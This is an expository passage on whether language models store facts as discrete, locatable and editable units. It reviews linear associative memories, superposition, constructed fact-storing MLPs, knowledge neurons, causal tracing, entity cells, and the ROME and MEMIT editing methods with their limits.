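All four weights have changed, but the capital of Italy is still Rome.

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), capital of France | (1, 2), Paris | (4, 0), Lyon |
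| (−0.8, 0.6), capital of Italy | (3, 1), Rome | (3, 1), Rome |
| (1, 0), an unrelated input | (−1.8, 0.4) | (0, −0.8) |

Rome survives because the two keys are perpendicular. Their overlap, or dot product, is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. For keys of length one, the effect of this kind of edit on any input x is:

change in output = (overlap of x with the edited key) × (new value − old value)

ROME, a well-known method for editing language models, makes a related kind of change to the weights of an MLP layer.

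The same arithmetic shows which facts contributed to an output. The output for an input x is the overlap of x with France's key times Paris, plus the overlap of x with Italy's key times Rome. When the input is Italy's key, the French fact contributes nothing, even though every weight that helps store it is used in the calculation. So the connections that encode both facts can be active while only one of the facts is. According to Forster and Saidel, Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on this being impossible.

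The unrelated input in the table, (1, 0), overlaps with France's key by 0.6, so the edit shifts its output by 0.6 × (3, −2) = (1.8, −1.2). If (1, 0) had been the key for the capital of Spain, the edit would have corrupted that fact. No choice of weights can avoid this while leaving Rome intact, because (1, 0) is 0.6 times France's key minus 0.8 times Italy's, so the outputs for those two keys determine its output. In general, a linear memory whose keys have d numbers can hold at most d facts whose values are exact and fully independent.

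Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the two facts only look mixed together. If we measure inputs along the directions of the two keys, the original grid becomes [[1, 3], [2, 1]], with Paris in the first column and Rome in the second. This is fair, but it makes the memory an example of the hidden discrete encoding they admitted might exist.

It also shows a problem for anyone who hopes to read facts from weights. We could have produced exactly the same W by storing the value (−1.8, 0.4) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2.6, 2.2) under the key (0, 1). Someone with only the four weights could not tell which pair of facts we had stored. They would also need to know which keys the rest of the system uses. Facts can therefore be discrete, and quite easy to edit for someone who knows the keys, even though the weights alone do not show what they are.

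Overlap may also help explain why Network A looked so tangled. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight of its inputs, six of them shared. In a linear memory with those inputs, this kind of edit to one proposition would shift the other by three quarters as much. A hidden layer can separate similar inputs, but Network A had only four hidden units to do it with.

### Superposition

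Writers on neural networks use "superposition" in two related senses. In Clark's work, as Stich explains, superpositional storage means that the same units and weights hold the information for many patterns. The memory above does this without interference between its two facts. In current research on transformers, superposition usually means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This creates interference, because a space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

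The interference can be small because spaces with many dimensions contain very many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. If a linear memory of this size used random keys, editing one fact would shift the output for another by about 1.6 percent as much as it shifted the output for the edited fact.

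Small overlaps can still add up. If the memory holds 4,096 other facts with values of the same length, together they will add an error to the output about as large as the correct value. But this error points in a roughly random direction, so it usually doesn't favour any one wrong answer very much. A language model only has to give the right word a higher score than every other word, which it can do even when the output vector is far from exact. This tolerance lets a memory hold many more facts than it has dimensions.

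The keys in a real model are not random, however. Its keys for "capital of France" and "capital of Italy" are probably similar, since the model handles the two phrases in similar ways. We should therefore expect editing one fact to affect closely related facts more than distant ones.

### MLPs built to store facts

Recent work has calculated MLP weights directly, instead of training them, to study how many facts a layer can hold. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, represent a set of facts as a list that assigns one value to each key. An MLP stores the list, by their definition, if its output for every key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

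Storing a set of facts requires a minimum number of weights. Suppose we want to record who wrote each of 16,000 books, with 16,000 possible authors for each. Picking out one author takes about 14 bits, so the whole list takes about 224,000 bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of keys (here, books) times the logarithm of the number of values (here, authors). Dugan and colleagues cite several studies that found trained language models store facts at this rate, up to a constant factor.

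Giving every fact its own neuron would be far less efficient. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a neuron has at least 8,192 weights, half for reading its input and half for writing its output. Using all of them to store one 14-bit fact would waste nearly all of their capacity. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore object in *MLPs are Hebbians* that storage in individual neurons cannot explain how much language models store. This is a good reason to expect trained models to spread most facts over shared weights.

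Dugan and colleagues' construction has three steps:

1. Give each value a short code. The codes can be much shorter than the full vectors, because their length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values.
2. Find weights for an encoder, the first part of the MLP, that convert each key into the code of its value. This amounts to solving a system of linear equations with one equation per key for each number in the code.
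3. Add a decoder, a matrix that expands each code into a full vector whose score is highest for the correct value.

The second step resembles the four-weight memory on a larger scale. Changing one key's value changes only that key's equations, but solving the system again may alter weights throughout the encoder. Every other key still gets exactly the right code because its equations have not changed. The MLP is therefore both distributed and discrete. However, we need the complete list of keys to set up the equations, and they guarantee nothing about other inputs.

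For values that are reasonably spread out, the number of weights in this construction grows at the best possible rate. Crowded values require more weights. A measure of how easy the values are to tell apart predicted the size needed, both for constructed MLPs and for trained ones (R² above 0.97). The constructed MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than those of an earlier construction, but ordinarily trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer again. When Dugan and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder instead of calculating them, the gap narrowed to about four times. The construction shows one efficient way to store facts, but training evidently finds more efficient ones, which may be organised differently.

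Garcia and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, analyse how reliably an MLP separates the correct value from the others. The margin of a fact is the score of its correct value minus the score of a wrong one. It has two parts, the signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from other facts whose keys overlap with its own. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they prove roughly that:

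smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (m × d))

F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. An MLP has a few times m × d weights, so doubling the number of facts at the same margin takes slightly more than twice as many weights. Clustered keys or values reduce the margin further.

Any positive margin is enough for an MLP to store a fact, but a transformer needs a larger margin to retrieve it reliably. The attention layer before the MLP supplies only an approximate key, and a small error can turn a narrow margin into a wrong answer. When Garcia and colleagues inserted MLPs of different widths into a transformer block, the block answered reliably only once the smallest margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that they could adjust the vectors so that an MLP stored more facts, but the transformer around it then retrieved a smaller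 share of them.

As an MLP nears its capacity, its margins narrow, so a small shift from editing one fact should be more likely to change the answer to another. Facts should therefore be less discrete in a nearly full memory than in one with spare capacity. Neither paper tests these implications for editing directly.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a linear associative memory that works on its neurons' responses, after a correction for correlations between those responses. The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied set of examples, including ones the model never learned, so it does not show that every MLP is a list of separate facts. As with the four weights above, it gives a list of items that would produce the MLP, which may not be the list the MLP learned in training.

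### Swapping one set of facts for another

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can use a fact-storing MLP as a replaceable part. They built an MLP for a random set of facts, froze its weights and trained a one-layer transformer around it. Each input was a string of meaningless tokens containing one key, and the transformer had to produce the matching value at the end. They then replaced the MLP with one that held different facts, without further training. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99 percent of the time, so it must have been getting them from the MLP, not from its attention weights.

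A second test used sentences about books, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". After a swap, the transformer again gave the new authors with more than 99 percent accuracy, and its average error (cross-entropy loss) on the other words rose by only about 3 percent. The team then compared swapping with ROME and two other editing methods in a model that held 16,000 of these facts. When they changed about 10 percent of the facts, swapping scored twice as high on a combined measure of whether the edits worked, carried over to paraphrases and left other facts intact. In Garcia and colleagues' version of this comparison, swapping was nearly perfect, while the other methods scored as low as about 30 percent. However, the other methods were designed for large language models, and Dugan and colleagues had to adapt them to a one-layer transformer.

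Swapping replaces a whole set of facts at once, so it is better evidence that factual memory can be a separate part of the model than that each fact is stored separately within that part. To change one author by swapping, a developer would build a new MLP from the full list of facts with one entry altered. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, or knows all the keys the model uses to look up facts.

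The researchers also had to design the transformer to make swapping possible. They removed the residual connections, which normally carry each vector past a layer, and fixed parts of the attention layer so that keys reached the MLP almost unchanged. In the test with books, they added a second small component for ordinary language and a router that chose between it and the fact-storing MLP. An ordinary language model has dozens of layers that add to the same residual stream, and nothing in its training requires a particular MLP to hold only facts. The experiments show that a transformer can use a replaceable store of facts, but leave open whether ordinary training produces one.

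The facts in these experiments were also independent of one another. Knowing who wrote *1984* doesn't help in working out who wrote *It*, so the MLP had to store every pair. Much of what a language model knows is not independent in this way. Ramsey and colleagues never trained Network A on "Cats have legs", but it gave the right output, presumably because cats and dogs shared fur, paws and fleas in its training data. To remove that proposition, a developer would have to change what the network had learned about how cats resemble dogs, because it isn't stored as a separate item that could be deleted.

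## Whether single facts can be located in a model

A fact can be discrete and still be hard to find, as in the four-weight memory. Researchers have nevertheless looked for small parts of trained models, such as a single layer or a few neurons, that store one fact and do little else.

### What would count as finding a fact

Suppose researchers suspect that ten neurons hold the fact (France, capital, Paris). The neurons are *necessary* if the model can no longer answer "Paris" without them. They are *sufficient* if restoring them alone brings "Paris" back in a run where the model has lost the fact. They are *specific* if interfering with them leaves other answers unchanged, such as the capital of Italy or the currency of France. Each test is easy to pass alone, because the whole network is necessary and sufficient for every fact it knows, and interfering with a neuron that does nothing leaves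 every other answer unchanged.

A part of a model can also pass two tests and fail the third. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off attention heads in Llama and Qwen models to find the ones that particular skills depend on. Switching off five heads lowered scores in a skill such as mathematics by up to 60 percent and hardly affected unrelated tasks. But when the researchers kept those heads and switched off most of the others, the models also did badly at the skill.

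That test of sufficiency is too strict for any fact to pass, because a model always needs other parts to read the question and produce a word. Studies of facts usually leave the rest of the model running. A test of necessity can also be too strict. If a model stores the capital of France in two places, neither place is necessary, even though researchers could locate both.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

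The search for facts in MLP layers grew out of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but most research at the time was about attention. Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers work like lookup tables, in which a neuron's input weights are the key and its output vector is the value.

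"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined what the keys (the neurons' input weights) respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. It sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons at random and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages that ended in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned meaning, such as television programmes or ranges of time.

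Geva and colleagues then converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the actual next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. In the lower ten layers, it almost never was. In the upper layers, the two matched for at most 3.5 percent of neurons, which is thousands of times better than chance.

These patterns are much broader than facts, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, no single neuron ranked the layer's top word first. A layer could therefore produce "Paris" from hundreds of neurons even if none of them ranked "Paris" first.

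Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to individual facts. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by raising its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with other wordings of the fact and kept only the neurons that scored high for most of them. This should filter out neurons tied to grammar or particular words.

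About four neurons per fact remained, out of nearly 37,000. The low number is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their filter until the average fell between two and five. What happened when they changed the neurons' activations is better evidence:

| Change to the neurons | Neurons found by the method | Neurons chosen only for high activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Probability of the right answer falls 29 percent | Falls 1.5 percent |
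| Doubled | Rises 31 percent | Falls 1.3 percent |

The neurons were also fairly specific. They responded to sentences that expressed the fact but hardly at all to other sentences that mentioned its subject. Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, while two with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 on average, so some of these neurons may concern capitals in general.

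The evidence that these neurons are necessary is weaker. A fall of 29 percent takes a probability of 0.8 to about 0.57, and a model would still give that answer. Either most of what produces "Dublin" is elsewhere in BERT, or other neurons compensate when these are suppressed. Doubling the neurons' activations doesn't test whether they are sufficient, because the model already had the fact.

### Causal tracing

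Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested sufficiency directly. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that uses the same prompt throughout:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first block. The model loses much of its information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
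3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vector at one position after one layer. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
5. Do this for every position and layer, and average the results over many facts.

The measure in the fourth step is:

recovery = P("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half of the loss. Vectors from late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding. When only the contributions of MLP layers were restored at the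 earlier site, recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

As with any patch, a large recovery after layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 itself produced the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored vectors while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, which must therefore have depended on MLPs in later layers. Vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because the relevant MLPs had already contributed to them. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values didn't produce this pattern.

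Meng and colleagues proposed, based on causal tracing, that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. The outputs of these MLPs accumulate, and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This proposal concerns where recall happens in general and doesn't assign each fact its own location. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. They tested the idea by rewriting weights in one such layer, though whether causal tracing predicts where edits work is a separate question.

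Causal tracing points to different places in different models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the procedure on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers did. But cutting off those same attention layers in a second test barely reduced the recovery, which conflicts with the first result. Choe and colleagues then zeroed five neighbouring layers at a time and again found that attention mattered more in Qwen. However, this test counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject, so it measured recall about the subject in general. An overseer who had learned to find facts in Llama might have to start again with Qwen.

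### How many layers one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only certain layers process "Angela Merkel" and replaced the activations at the other layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the other layers to process her name. They searched for sets of layers from which none could be removed without losing the correct answer.

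Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 facts in each of two models. To produce the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B needed about five of its 32 layers on average and Qwen3 8B about seven of its 36, nearly all of them early. For about 80 percent of facts in each model, the search also found another set of layers that led to the right answer, usually a larger set that ended much deeper in the network. They conclude that it is "simplistic and misleading" to think of facts as located in specific MLP layers.

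This is good evidence that recall takes several steps, but weaker evidence that the fact itself is spread over several layers, since some steps may only combine the tokens of a name or convert a result into a form later layers can use. It is also unclear whether the models ever use the second route in normal operation. But the second route matters to anyone who wants to remove a fact, because it might still work after they block the first.

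### Facts or patterns of wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They agreed that researchers can find small sets of neurons that influence factual answers, but argued that these neurons track which words tend to go together and do not store knowledge.

A later study applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between a singular word ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those"). The method picked out one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, about as sharply as it does for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural words such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually appears beside plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural, since English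 allows "scattered rioting". The neuron seemed to track which words usually appear together more closely than it tracked grammatical number. Although suppression shifted the probabilities, it flipped at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form.

Niu and colleagues also tested facts rewritten with Meng and colleagues' method. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model's answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. The edits nearly always worked on the edited wording, but much less often when the researchers reversed the fact or used a synonym. Niu and colleagues also found that many facts lack the clear division between an early and a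 late site that Meng and colleagues had seen in their averages.

I don't think the grammar result by itself counts against localised facts, since a model could store grammar and facts in the same way. The failed reversals could mean that the model has a second record stored under "Ottawa". That would make the fact harder to find completely, but it would not make the first record a mere pattern of wording. The toothache example is stronger evidence against localised facts. Somebody who knows what a toothache is doesn't need a separate fact for "tooth pain", so the edit changed something narrower than the knowledge people wanted to change.

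*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives a clearer case of neurons that influence answers without storing them. Balogh used Dai and colleagues' method to score neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. The same eight neurons were among the top scorers for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whereas neurons that stored particular facts should differ between prompts about Paris and Jupiter. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them strengthened the effect of the answer that earlier layers had prepared.

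Balogh compares the neurons to road signs, which can send many drivers the wrong way if changed but don't contain the towns they point to. The experiment is small and covers only the last layer of one model, while causal tracing in the same model family points to the middle layers. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts.

### Entity cells

The subject of a fact may be easier to locate than the fact itself. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was a direction in the model's activations,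 and such a direction can be spread across many neurons.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that do a similar job. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. They searched seven models from five families for a cell for each of 200 well-known people, places, films and other subjects.

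To find a cell for Donald Trump, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They compared each activation with the same neuron's activations on 399 general prompts:

z = (activation − the neuron's average) / the neuron's usual spread

They then gave each neuron a stability score across the prompts about Trump:

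stability = (average of z)² / (spread of z)

The score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. A neuron with z values of 9 and 11 has an average of 10 and a spread of 1, so it scores 100. One with values of 5 and 15 has the same average but a spread of 5, so it scores 20. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than half a million MLP neurons in 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six layers. The candidate for Barack Obama usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled or rephrased the name, and the candidate for Paris stayed the same across several scripts. However, some neuron always has the highest score, so Yona and colleagues had to intervene on the candidates to find out whether they had any effect.

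They first suppressed each candidate cell by multiplying its activation by a number that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. When they suppressed the Obama cell at −3, a measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppression substantially harmed recall about the cell's own subject without disrupting the model generally.

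They then tested whether activating a cell could restore recall. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many subjects. This average marked X as an entity without identifying which one. Next, they activated the Obama cell at X and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions. They counted only the 109 questions that the model had answered correctly by this standard when given the real name.

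| What the model received at X | Right answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Average vector only | 1.8 percent |
| Average vector and another subject's cell | 1.8 percent |
| Average vector and the right cell | 63.3 percent |

Activating a single neuron worked for 41 of 79 subjects, and activating the top few together worked for 42, so one neuron was nearly always as good as several. For many famous subjects in this model, one neuron out of half a million is enough to make the model answer as if the name were in its input.

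### Limits of the evidence for entity cells

The effects are strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. Further training of that model to follow instructions left the top cell unchanged for 190 of the 200 subjects. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the effects were weaker, and other families varied widely:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, cells that passed activation |
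|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo's activation results look good, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also harmed recall about the comparison subject, so its cells may be less specific.

All 200 subjects in the study are popular. Paris and Barack Obama appear very often in training data, which may be why a model has neurons dedicated to them. Overseers are more likely to be interested in an obscure pathogen or a particular chemical route, and the study doesn't show whether those have dedicated neurons too.

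The suppression test is also harsher than ordinary ablation, because multiplying a cell's activation by −3 reverses its usual contribution and triples it. That could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would have identified him without the cell. The result shows that reversing the cell's activation can block recall, but recall may not require the cell.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the activation result may be somewhat optimistic. They tried up to nine strengths for each subject, the largest being 200 times the natural difference from the average, and reported the best result. They also used only two prompts per subject to find the cells, and scored only the first token of each answer.

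The cells aren't always specific to one entity either. In Yona and colleagues' list, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The method reads neurons at the last token of a name, so a cell may respond to the word "Madrid" in both names. If so, the model must use something else to distinguish the city from the football club.

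### Access and storage

Even finding a perfect entity cell for Obama would not locate any single fact about him. A neuron contributes the same output vector for every question, varying only in strength. The Obama cell therefore contributes the same vector whether the model is asked for his wife or his birthplace, and another part of the model has to select the right answer.

The cell's vector might contain many facts about Obama in superposition, and later layers might select one. Or the vector might only identify Obama, while later layers supply the facts. Yona and colleagues favour the second view and write that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". This view also fits the finding from causal tracing that MLPs add information about a subject after the earliest layers have processed its name. But neither suppressing nor activating the cell can show which view is correct,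 because the later layers are intact in both tests.

Part of a model can pass all three tests for finding a fact, by being necessary, sufficient and specific, without storing the fact. Suppose a library keeps a single catalogue card for each book. If a card is removed, readers can't find that book, and if it is put back, they can. Other books are unaffected. The card passes all three tests, but the text of the book is on a shelf somewhere else.

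To show that part of a model stores a fact, researchers need to show that moving the part into another model also transfers the answer. Dugan and colleagues did this with their small transformer, which gave the new MLP's answers when its MLP was replaced. For an ordinary language model, researchers could use Sun and colleagues' weight patching to copy the suspected part into a model that had never learned the fact. If the part only helped the original model access a fact stored elsewhere, copying it would not produce the right answer, because the second model doesn't have the fact.

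An auditor can use a point of access to tell that a model recognises a subject, but not what information the model stores about it. A developer who wants to remove that information can use the point of access to block questions, but the information stays in the weights. Suppressing a cell for a pathogen might stop a model from answering questions that name the pathogen, but a user who instead described its genome and the symptoms it causes might still get an answer.

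## Whether one fact can be changed or erased without touching others

A developer doesn't need to know where a model stores a fact if some change to the weights corrects it without other damage. Facts are separable to the extent that such changes exist. An edit can fail by changing too much or too little. If a developer changes the capital of France to Lyon, the model's answers about the capital of Italy and the currency of France should stay the same, but it should also say "Lyon" when asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands.

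### ROME

Meng and colleagues designed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their idea that MLP layers in the middle of a model recall facts about a subject. ROME changes one matrix, W, which converts the neuron responses of one MLP layer into the layer's output. It treats W as a linear associative memory, like the grid of four weights described earlier. The key is the list of neuron responses at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output there. To make Lyon the capital of France, ROME takes three steps:

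1. **Find the key, k.** Run the model on "France" after 50 short random openings and average the neuron responses.
2. **Find the new value, v.** Search for an output vector that makes the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "France is a".
3. **Change W** so that k produces exactly v, while other keys produce nearly the same outputs as before.

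The third step has an exact solution. Suppose that W already fits the old keys, K, to the old values, V, with the smallest possible squared error. It then satisfies WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The new matrix, W′, should keep the error on the old facts as small as possible while meeting the condition W′k = v. Adding that condition with a Lagrange multiplier, Λ, gives:

W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore:

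W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means. It can alter every weight in W, but it moves the layer's output along only one direction. For any other input x:

change in output = (kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k) × (v − Wk)

Without the covariance term C, this would be the overlap rule from the four-weight memory. C records the directions that many keys share. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks those directions, so the edit depends mostly on what is distinctive about France's key. Suppose France's key is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Italy's is (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first number represents something all countries share. The keys overlap by 0.64, so a plain edit would shift Italy's output by 64 percent as much as France's. If C is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the others, the shift falls to 0.0064 / 0.3664, or less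 than 2 percent.

This protection has two limits. First, nobody has a list of the keys a trained model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The estimate protects directions that are common in that text but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact survives. Second, the key corresponds to France as a whole rather than to its capital. A question about the French currency produces much the same key, so the edit changes the layer's output for that question too.

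In Meng and colleagues' own tests, editing a fact did little damage to the model's answers about similar subjects. They inserted false facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects where the old answer was still right, it was more probable than the new one in 83.0 percent of cases before editing and 78.9 percent after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered this figure to 10.3 percent.

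### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its results in GPT-J began to deteriorate at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT doesn't require each new fact to be exact. It minimises the total error over old and new facts together, which gives this change to a layer's weights:

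change in W = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the differences between the outputs the developer wants and the current ones, and C is now an average over sampled text. The number λ, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the update favours old facts over new ones.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

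After 10,000 simultaneous edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, and in 88.6 percent with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the right answer remained more probable in 73.7 percent of cases, down from 83.5 percent before the edits. When the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times instead, all three figures were about 50 percent, no better than chance. Meng and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of networks would lead to more practical ways to "edit, control, and audit models".

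### A successful edit does not show where a fact was stored

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The researchers traced each fact, applied ROME at different layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

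At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, while the tracing effect explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent.

The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others. However, because edits worked at almost every layer, a successful edit does little to confirm where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or similar subjects, or when they used GPT-2 XL.

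They then tried versions of the task that resembled tracing more closely, including one that erased the true answer instead of replacing it. They used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Once they accounted for the choice of layer, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. So knowing where tracing located a fact hardly helped them erase it either, at least in these two fairly small models with short English prompts.

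A ROME edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because ROME searches for any vector that makes the whole model answer "Lyon". The edit may only outweigh the push towards "Paris" from other layers. Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

A developer correcting a drug dose might accept an edit that only outweighs the old answer. The same kind of edit is much worse for removing dangerous knowledge, because the original information is still in the model.

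### Ripple effects

When one fact changes, others usually should too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They built a test from 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to work out which other answers should change. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact, and only questions whose supporting facts the model had known before the edit.

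The table shows ROME's results in GPT-2 XL for four kinds of question, with examples for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas.

| Kind of question | Example | Right answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | 26.5 percent |
| Fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.9 percent |
| Indirect description of the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 percent |
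| Unaffected fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 percent |

The first three rows show edits that changed too little. The model may have a separate record under the other name, as it may have when the edit to Canada's capital failed in reverse, so these failures don't necessarily mean that facts are inseparable. Separate records would support separability, but they would also mean that changing one entry might not fully correct an error.

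The last row is direct evidence against separability. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before the edit but got most of them wrong afterward, even though the edit gave no reason to change the answers. We should expect this kind of damage from a method whose key represents the whole subject. Meng and colleagues' tests of similar subjects would miss it because they use questions about other people, not Prince.

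Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave after ROME edits. Most were new errors, since the model had kept its original answer in only 20.5 percent of cases. In 45 percent it gave no definite answer, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in 34.5 percent it named the wrong thing or wrote unrelated text.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. When the prompt began with "Imagine that" and the new fact, LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. On questions about unaffected facts concerning popular subjects, it scored 78.0 percent with the prompt and 20.6 percent after the edit. LLaMA could evidently work out many consequences of a new fact it had read, so poor reasoning does not fully explain its failures after editing. ROME changed the answer to the edited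 question but did not make the new fact available for everything else.

Larger models handled ripple effects better, which is some reason to expect improvement in current models. But in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on popular subjects.

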